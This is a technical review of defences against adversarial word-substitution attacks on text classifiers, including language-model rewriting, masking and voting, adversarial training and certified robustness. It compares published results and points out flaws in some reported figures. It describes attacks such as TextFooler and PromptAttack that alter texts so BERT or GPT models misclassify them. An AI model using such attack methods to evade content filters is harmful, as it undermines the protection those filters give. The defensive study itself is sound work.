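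Restoring the exact original tokens recovered full accuracy, so the remaining errors mattered. A wrong correction can read smoothly while changing the meaning, and a mistyped number is usually still a valid number. A single number can determine the answer to a maths problem, but a film review usually expresses its opinion more than once, so a classifier may still label it correctly after a poor repair.

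Asking the language model to correct the text could be much worse. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote content that the questions depended on.

### Rewriting with a language model

A stronger language model can rewrite a text before it reaches the classifier. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, to check a text for odd characters, words, sentence structure and meaning. The model then returns a cleaned text with an explanation. The attacks targeted GPT-3.5 and used an existing method called PromptAttack.

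Rewriting lowered the attack's success rate from 56.0% to 40.9% on film-review sentences from SST-2, and from 38.7% to 30.1% on long film reviews. A stronger version of the attack still succeeded on 48.6% of the SST-2 sentences, down from 75.2%.

In one example, a mostly favourable review ended with "I hate the movie". The model attributed "hate" to an attacker and changed it to "love". That was probably right, but people do write contradictory reviews, and this kind of rewriting could reverse their opinions. Guan and colleagues measured attack success, overlap with the original text and readers' views of the explanations, none of which shows how often rewriting distorts a text that no one has attacked.

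Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, report much larger gains from rewriting with GPT-3.5, which raised BERT's accuracy on AG News items altered by TextFooler from 19.4% to 81.3%. But their main prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label, which an operator who needs a classifier wouldn't know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would give that label.

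A prompt without the instruction to correct the label reached 78.0%, which Moraffah and colleagues take as evidence that the method works when the label is unknown. But a prompt that asked only for a paraphrase, and certainly included no label, reached only 52.7%, which is the safest estimate of what an operator could expect from the method. The paper also lists 95.1% accuracy on unaltered texts, but it gives the same figure for plain BERT, so that figure apparently doesn't measure the effect of rewriting them.

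Their examples show that a classifier may need little of the original wording to recover the correct prediction. In one news item, the attack had replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter". GPT-3.5 kept the odd phrase and rearranged the words around it, and the classifier again predicted the correct topic, with 98% confidence.

An operator can instead train a smaller rewriter. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) trains a T5 model on pairs of altered and original texts, so that it learns to undo changes from every stage of an attack.

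### Finding and replacing suspect words

DISP, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) presented in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, changes only the words that look suspicious:

1. A version of BERT, trained on random character and word changes, marks each token as altered or unaltered.
2. For each marked token, a second BERT sees the two tokens on either side and predicts an embedding for the missing one.
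3. DISP replaces the marked token with the word whose embedding is closest to this prediction.
4. The unchanged classifier reads the repaired text.

In one review, DISP replaced the misspelling "orignal" with "imaginative", which was the wrong word but led to the right label. Across all the attacks on SST-2, DISP raised accuracy from 63.5% to 80.8%. When Zhou and colleagues instead restored the original words wherever DISP had marked a token, accuracy rose only to 84.3%, so recovering the exact word added little.

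On long film reviews, when the attack replaced a word with one of its neighbours in an embedding space, DISP found only 21% of the altered words. Yet accuracy rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% for unaltered reviews. Most of these recoveries can't have come from repairing the altered word. DISP may have overturned fragile wrong predictions by changing other words.

A wrong replacement can also cause a misclassification. One review, misspelt in three places, described a film as a "painfully funny ode to bad behavior". DISP replaced "funny" with "silly", and the prediction became negative.

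These tests used a weak attack. Zhou and colleagues tried 50 altered versions of each text and kept one that changed the prediction, if any did. TextFooler's step-by-step search is much more effective, so the results don't show how DISP would perform against it.

### Masking, refilling and averaging

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, don't try to find the altered words. They make ten copies of the text, mask random words in each, and insert extra blanks between words. BERT fills all the blanks, and the classifier's probabilities are averaged over the refilled copies:

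$$p(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\hat{x}_i)_y$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the $i$th refilled copy and $N = 10$. If the classifier rated four copies of a review 80%, 81%, 76% and 79% positive, the average would be 79%. Each copy still contains some altered words, but often not the combination that caused the wrong prediction. RS&V's vote over random synonyms works similarly, whereas Zhu and colleagues' RTD-Guard masks words only to detect an attack.

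Purification works much better when it averages over several refilled copies of the text. In a test on 100 long film reviews, TextFooler cut an undefended BERT's accuracy to 10%. Purification with a standard classifier raised accuracy to 20% with one refilled copy and 72% with several. Training the classifier and the word-filler together, with extra training against small changes to their embeddings, raised it to 86%. The main results below use this combined version, so not all of the gain comes from purification.

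Using more than ten copies didn't help further. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging over more copies smooths out the random variation in the scores, which makes it easier for the attacker to see which replacements work.

This test was harder than those for DISP or GPT-3.5 because the attacker could query the defended system. In one review where TextFooler failed, it produced phrases like "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", and the classifier was still 80% confident in the right label. Text this badly damaged may no longer be useful to the attacker.

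Later methods also work without identifying the altered words. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffuseDef adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text and removes the noise in several steps. It then averages the results, so it recovers a label without producing a repaired text.

### When recovery costs more than it gains

The table compares accuracy before and after each recovery step. For ExplainableGuard, it covers only texts that GPT-3.5 classified correctly before the attack.

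| Method | Texts and attack | Altered texts | Unaltered texts | Added work per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainableGuard | SST-2, PromptAttack | 44.0% → 59.1% | not measured | one call to a reasoning model |
| Plain paraphrase | AG News, TextFooler | 19.4% → 52.7% | not measured | one call to GPT-3.5 |
| DISP | SST-2, random edits | 63.5% → 80.8% | 92.3% → 92.3% | one BERT run, plus one per suspect word |
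| DISP | IMDB, random edits | 85.7% → 93.1% | 94.3% → 93.8% | same |
| Masking and refilling | IMDB, limited TextFooler | 20.4% → 81.5% | 94.1% → 93.0% | ten refills and nine more classifications |
| Masking and refilling | AG News, limited TextFooler | 32.8% → 61.5% | 92.0% → 90.6% | same |

The limited version of TextFooler chooses from 12 candidates for each word instead of 50. The attacks differ too much for the table to show which method is best. In the table, masking and refilling raises accuracy on AG News by 28.7 points on altered texts and lowers it by 1.4 points on unaltered ones.

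That loss matters, even if it seems small, because most messages are unaltered. If a filter with these accuracies receives a million messages a day and one in 1,000 is altered, the number of correct predictions changes as follows.

| | Altered | Unaltered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Correct without recovery | 328 | 919,080 | 919,408 |
| Correct with recovery | 615 | 905,094 | 905,709 |

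Recovery corrects 287 predictions on altered messages but causes 13,986 additional mistakes on the rest. If $G$ is the gain on altered texts and $L$ is the loss on unaltered ones, recovery improves overall accuracy only when the share of altered texts is above

$$\pi^* = \frac{L}{L+G} = \frac{1.4}{1.4+28.7} \approx 4.7\%$$

Recovery gains more on long film reviews, so it breaks even there when about 1.8% of texts are altered. These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious. If one message in 1,000 were altered, recovery on AG News would be worthwhile only if correcting a prediction on an altered text mattered about 49 times as much as avoiding a mistake on an unaltered one. That weighting might be reasonable for detecting phishing, but probably not for sorting news.

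An operator can lose fewer correct predictions by running recovery only on texts that a detector flags. Suppose the detector catches 97.5% of altered texts and flags 10% of unaltered ones, as RTD-Guard did on AG News. If recovery helps and harms flagged texts as often as the average text, the share of altered messages at which its corrections equal its mistakes falls to about 0.5%, or one in 200. If only one message in 1,000 were altered, recovery would correct about 280 predictions for every 1,400 mistakes it caused. For corrections to outnumber mistakes at that rate, the detector would have to flag no more than about 2% of unaltered texts while still catching 97.5% of altered ones.

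### Do closer paraphrases make recovery harder?

A closer paraphrase gives a defender fewer odd words to find. On SST-2, DISP's F1 score for locating altered words was 0.73 when the attacker used random words and 0.51 when it used neighbours of the original words in an embedding space. DISP also recovered only 46% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring words, compared with 62% for random words. But neighbouring words had reduced accuracy less, so accuracy after recovery was about 78% in both cases.

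Masking and refilling worked better against closer replacements. When TextFooler could choose only from the 12 nearest candidates for each word, this method regained 83% of the accuracy lost on long film reviews. With 50 candidates, which include more distant words, it regained 53%. On AG News, the figures were 48% and 21%. A shorter list also gives the attacker fewer options, so closeness in meaning may not explain the whole difference, but these results don't support the claim that closer paraphrases make the label harder to recover.

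Repairing an altered text may be unnecessary if a stronger model can classify it correctly. GPT-4o gave news items and long reviews altered by LBA their original label almost as often as it did the unaltered versions, but it performed much worse on film-review sentences. For news and long reviews, sending suspicious texts to a stronger classifier may therefore work better than repairing them for a weaker one.

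This works less well when attackers target the stronger model, as LBA did with the model listed as GPT-4o. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also attacks language models that classify texts without task-specific training.

Stronger models also make errors on altered texts. In the typing-error study by Zhu and colleagues, hitting a neighbouring key in 10% of the words lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tasks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. The study tested random misspellings in reasoning tasks, and newer models may do better, but an operator should test a stronger classifier on altered texts before relying on it.

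## Training and certifying models against word substitution

An operator can also change the classifier itself so that fewer altered texts fool it. Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked texts. Certified robustness methods go further by proving that no change within a stated set can alter a prediction.

### Learning from attacks

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the original texts. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each text:

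$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $J$ for the loss and $S(x)$ for the set of permitted rewordings of $x$. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts and attack the classifier in its present state.
2. Give each altered text the label of its original and add it to the batch.
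3. Update the weights, then attack the updated classifier with the next batch.

If replacing "great" with "grand" in a positive review makes the classifier label it negative, the next update trains the classifier to label the altered review positive.

Checking every rewording is impossible even for a 20-word review, so the defender must rely on the worst version an attack can find, and faster attacks make that search more practical. TextFooler needed about 1,134 queries per long film review, so attacking the 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take about 28 million classifier runs. BERT-Attack, at 454 queries per review, would take about 11 million. HotFlip uses gradients instead of queries and needs even less computation. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) notes that adversarial training still takes much longer than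 ordinary training, even with fast white-box attacks.

Some defenders save time by generating the altered texts once, before training. But the classifier changes during training, so these texts may no longer target its weaknesses. Others use gradients to shift the embeddings slightly instead of altering the text. This is fast, but it trains the classifier on embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

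The second step also assumes that the attack preserved the label. The nine attacks in the human study by Dyrmishi and colleagues changed the true label of roughly 22% of short reviews. Training on such texts with their original labels would teach the classifier many wrong answers.

### Training on one attack and facing another

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of training on RoBERTa. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News under three attacks. FreeLB is one of the training methods that shift embeddings, and the DeepWordBug attack misspells words.

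| Training | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| HotFlip examples | 21.3% | 26.8% | 37.6% |
| Synonym swaps | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
| FreeLB | 24.6% | 28.3% | 44.0% |

Training on HotFlip examples helped a little against TextFooler and not at all against BERT-Attack. On long film reviews, this training lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks from 48.5% to 42.5%. On SNLI, training on synonym swaps raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.9% to 14.2%, but only from 0.6% to 1.8% under BERT-Attack, whose replacements don't come from a fixed list of synonyms.

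A classifier can learn to resist the words that one attack tends to choose and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Training on several attacks seems a natural remedy, and *destroR* measured how much it helps Bangla sentiment classifiers. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after training, averaged over five models and four datasets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attack families |
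|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The broadest training did best, but the BAE attack still succeeded more than half the time. The choice of model mattered more than the training. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and on 64.2% against BanglishBERT.

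*destroR* did not run a matching test on models without adversarial training, so its results can't show how much the training helped. It also used only one random seed and did not have people check the altered texts. That check matters especially for BAE, which often changed the true label of English texts. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics chip with models of at most a billion parameters, so they don't show how well this training works on much larger models.

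### Voting over masked copies

A model trained against known attacks may still fail against a new one. A certificate guarantees that the model's prediction for a given input stays the same under every change in a stated set, whichever attack produces the change.

RanMASK, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, hides most of a text and takes a vote:

1. Train a classifier on texts with a fixed share of their words masked at random.
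2. For each new text, make many copies and mask the same share of words in each, at random.
3. Classify every copy and return the class with the most votes.

An attacker who changes a few words can only affect the copies in which at least one of those words is still visible. If the text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them and the attacker changes $d$, the share of copies that contain a changed word is

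$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the worst case, all these copies voted for the right class before the attack and all of them switch. The prediction is still safe if

$$\underline{p} - \Delta > 0.5$$

where $\underline{p}$ is a lower bound on the right class's share of the vote over all possible copies. Nobody can classify all of them, so the defender samples some and allows for sampling error. If 4,540 of 5,000 copies vote "positive", the true share is at least 90% with 95% confidence.

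If each copy of a 20-word review keeps two words and the attacker changes four words of the review, $\Delta = 1 - 120/190 = 0.368$. The guaranteed share is then $0.9 - 0.368 = 0.532$, which is above one half, so the prediction can't change. With five changed words, $\Delta$ is 0.447 and the guaranteed share falls to 0.453. The certificate covers any four changes, including misspellings and words that no synonym list contains.

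Zeng and colleagues use a less cautious rule. The right class can lose a copy's vote only if that copy voted for it before the attack, so they subtract $\beta\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of right votes among the copies that show a word the attacker will change. They estimate $\beta$ as the right class's overall share of the vote. If that share is 0.8, the cautious rule certifies three changes in the 20-word review and theirs certifies four, since $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.368 = 0.505$.

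The estimate is accurate on average for randomly chosen words, but an attacker picks the words that matter most. Copies that show those words probably vote correctly more often than other copies. If all of them voted correctly and then switched to a wrong class after four word changes, the right class would keep only 43% of the vote. The published numbers of certified words depend on this estimate, so they are not strictly proven.

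The table gives those numbers for RoBERTa. "Certified words" means the number of changes the certificate covers for at least half of the texts.

| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News certified words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

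Masking more words makes each masked copy less likely to contain a changed word, but it also hides words the classifier needs. The problem is worst for film-review sentences because so few of their words express the opinion. At 90% masking, the classifier learns nothing useful from these sentences.

For an AG News item of average length with four words left unmasked, certifying five word changes requires 84% of the vote under the less cautious rule and 90% under the strict one. *MaskPure* (2024) uses the same estimate to certify a purification defence. It presents the defence as more efficient because it reaches its best result, two certified word changes, with 60% of the words masked. But RanMASK also certifies two changes at 60% masking, with higher accuracy (95.7% against 94.0%). *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank texts.

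The vote takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies per prediction when they measured certificates. One prediction would take almost four seconds at the speed of the BERT classifier in the RTD-Guard timing test.

A certificate against changes to any two words also covers edits that should change the label. If someone changes "great" to "awful" in a certified positive review, the classifier will still label it positive. For short reviews, a certificate that covers many word changes may not be desirable.

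### Limiting how far the output can move

Another way to certify a classifier is to calculate how far its scores can move when its input changes. The older method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates, layer by layer, the range of every number in the network when each word could be any of its synonyms. These ranges become very wide in large networks such as BERT.

Bouri and Saoud instead limit the slopes. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) has one entry $M_{ij}$ for each output $i$ and input number $j$, chosen so that the slope never exceeds it:

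$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad\text{for all } x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Suppose a synonym changes two embedding values by 0.4 and 0.3, and the matrix entries for both classes are 0.5 and 0.2. Each class's score can then change by at most $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.26$. The correct class's lead can shrink by at most 0.52, so the synonym cannot change the prediction if the lead is 0.8, but it might if the lead is 0.4.

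During training, GBM adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss, which encourages the network to have smaller slopes. One pass over IMDB with a bidirectional LSTM took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of network that, like an LSTM, reads text in sequence.

For an LSTM, the matrix covers a single step of the network. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports computing its version of the penalty only for the last step in each direction. Changing an early word affects that step through the network's running memory, and the matrix doesn't limit how much that memory has already changed. The penalty may make the network more robust, but it doesn't by itself certify the prediction for a whole text.

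S-GBT also limits the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. With $T_{ijk}$ as the limit on the second derivatives, its bound is

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

For the same $M$, this bound can never be tighter than the GBM bound, because it adds a term that is zero or positive, although Bouri and colleagues describe it as tighter certification. Any benefit must come from the extra penalty's effect on training. They cover LSTMs and convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks need a smooth activation function because the common ReLU has no curvature to penalise.

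Both papers report "certified robust accuracy", 84.3% for GBM on IMDB and 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo Answers. In their results tables, these are accuracies under a particle swarm attack, which searches for combinations of replacements. The attack can fail even when a combination that changes the prediction exists, so its failure doesn't certify robustness.

The two figures also use different denominators. S-GBT's covers only texts the classifier got right before the attack, while GBM's apparently covers a random sample of all texts. To make the two comparable, the last column of the table gives S-GBT's figure multiplied by its accuracy on unaltered texts.

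| Data and network | GBM, unaltered | GBM, attacked | S-GBT, unaltered | S-GBT, attacked, as reported | S-GBT, attacked, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 60% |

Bouri and colleagues report that S-GBT beats GBM by 23.4 points for the convolutional network on Yahoo. On the corrected figures, S-GBT is about ten points worse than GBM there, and it is worse in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and attack that they tested. GBM looks more useful. It hardly changed accuracy on unaltered texts, and on IMDB the ordinary convolutional network classified only 1.4% of texts correctly under the same attack.

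### Attacks outside the certificate

A certificate covers only the synonym set or number of changed words it specifies. *SAFER* (2020) certifies BERT and other classifiers by taking a vote over copies of the input text in which words are randomly replaced with synonyms. It needs only the classifier's outputs, but its guarantee covers only replacements from its own synonym table. An attacker who uses a language model to suggest replacements can easily find words outside that table.

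RanMASK covers such replacements if the attacker changes few enough words and keeps the text the same length, because it counts changes position by position. GBM and S-GBT also assume a fixed length. Paraphrasing a whole sentence changes far more words than these certificates allow.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends robustness certificates to word reordering, insertion and deletion. Like RanMASK, it takes a vote over randomly perturbed copies of the input, but it uses a perturbation suited to each type of edit and measures the size of each type in its own units.

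| Edit | Random disturbance | What the certificate limits | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | swaps that favour the closest synonyms | the synonyms' ranks, added up | 200 for a 50-word text, enough to give every word its fourth-closest synonym |
| Reordering | shuffling | the distances that words move, added up | 100 positions |
| Insertion | shuffling, plus noise in the embeddings | distance between embeddings | 2 for BERT, which covers 53% of random insertions from the five closest words |
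| Deletion | shuffling, plus blanking out words | number of deleted words | two words |

The limit for reordering is $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the groups in which words are shuffled and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes. With groups of 50 words and shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is 40. Swapping two neighbouring words counts as 2 towards that limit.

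The insertion certificate is much narrower than its name suggests, because an attacker can insert any word. When Zhang and colleagues drew from the 50 closest words instead of the five closest, the same limit covered only 11% of insertions.

With Text-CRS, BERT's certified accuracy on AG News was 92.8% against synonym substitution, 95.6% against reordering, 93.6% against insertion and 94.6% against deletion. An ordinary BERT scored 93.7% on unaltered texts. The certified figures set no minimum for how much change each text must withstand, and certified accuracy falls as that minimum rises. Certifying each text took 100,000 altered copies. Text-CRS does not cover paraphrases of whole sentences.

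### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

For the same classifier and the same permitted changes,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{accuracy against the best possible attack} \le \text{accuracy under a given attack}$$

A weak certificate makes certified accuracy too low, and a weak attack makes accuracy under attack too high. The two should be compared only when the certificate and the attack allow the same changes, but published comparisons often don't meet this condition. RanMASK certified at least half of the AG News texts against changes to five words. In one test TextFooler cut its accuracy to 42.7%, which is consistent with the certificate because TextFooler could change more than five words.

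A vote can also mislead an attack that relies on scores, much as rounding does. When nearly all copies agree, replacing one word may not change the vote, whereas an average of the copies' raw scores still shows small differences. The table shows BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler with both methods. Without a defence, accuracy under this attack was 5.6%.

| Defence | Vote | Average of raw scores |
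|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 51.9% | 47.3% |

When the label is chosen by vote, masking 5% of the words looks better than masking 90%, although masking 5% certifies robustness to almost no word changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend voting for real services and averaging for judging whether a defence works.

The Text-CRS tests are also easier because Zhang and colleagues created the altered texts by attacking undefended models, then gave them to the defended ones, so no attacker searched for weaknesses in the defence. On long film reviews altered by TextFooler, certified accuracy was 84.4% for Text-CRS and 83.8% for SAFER. Bouri and Saoud report that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on the same dataset was 9.5%. It was probably lower because that attack targeted the defended model. They also claim that GBM beats Text-CRS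 by 6.2 points, but the 84.4% they list for Text-CRS appears to come from the test with texts made for another model.

Zhang and colleagues report that Text-CRS beats SAFER by 64% in certified accuracy, averaged over five attacks. That average counts SAFER as zero on the four attacks it can't certify against. On TextFooler, which both can certify against, Text-CRS scores 88.0% and SAFER scores 86.5%.

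A tester can check a certificate by attacking the defended classifier directly, with full knowledge of the vote, and changing no more words than the certificate covers. RanMASK's sampling allows for an error on up to 5% of texts. If the attack succeeds more often than that, there is a mistake in the proof, the estimate of $\beta$ or the code.
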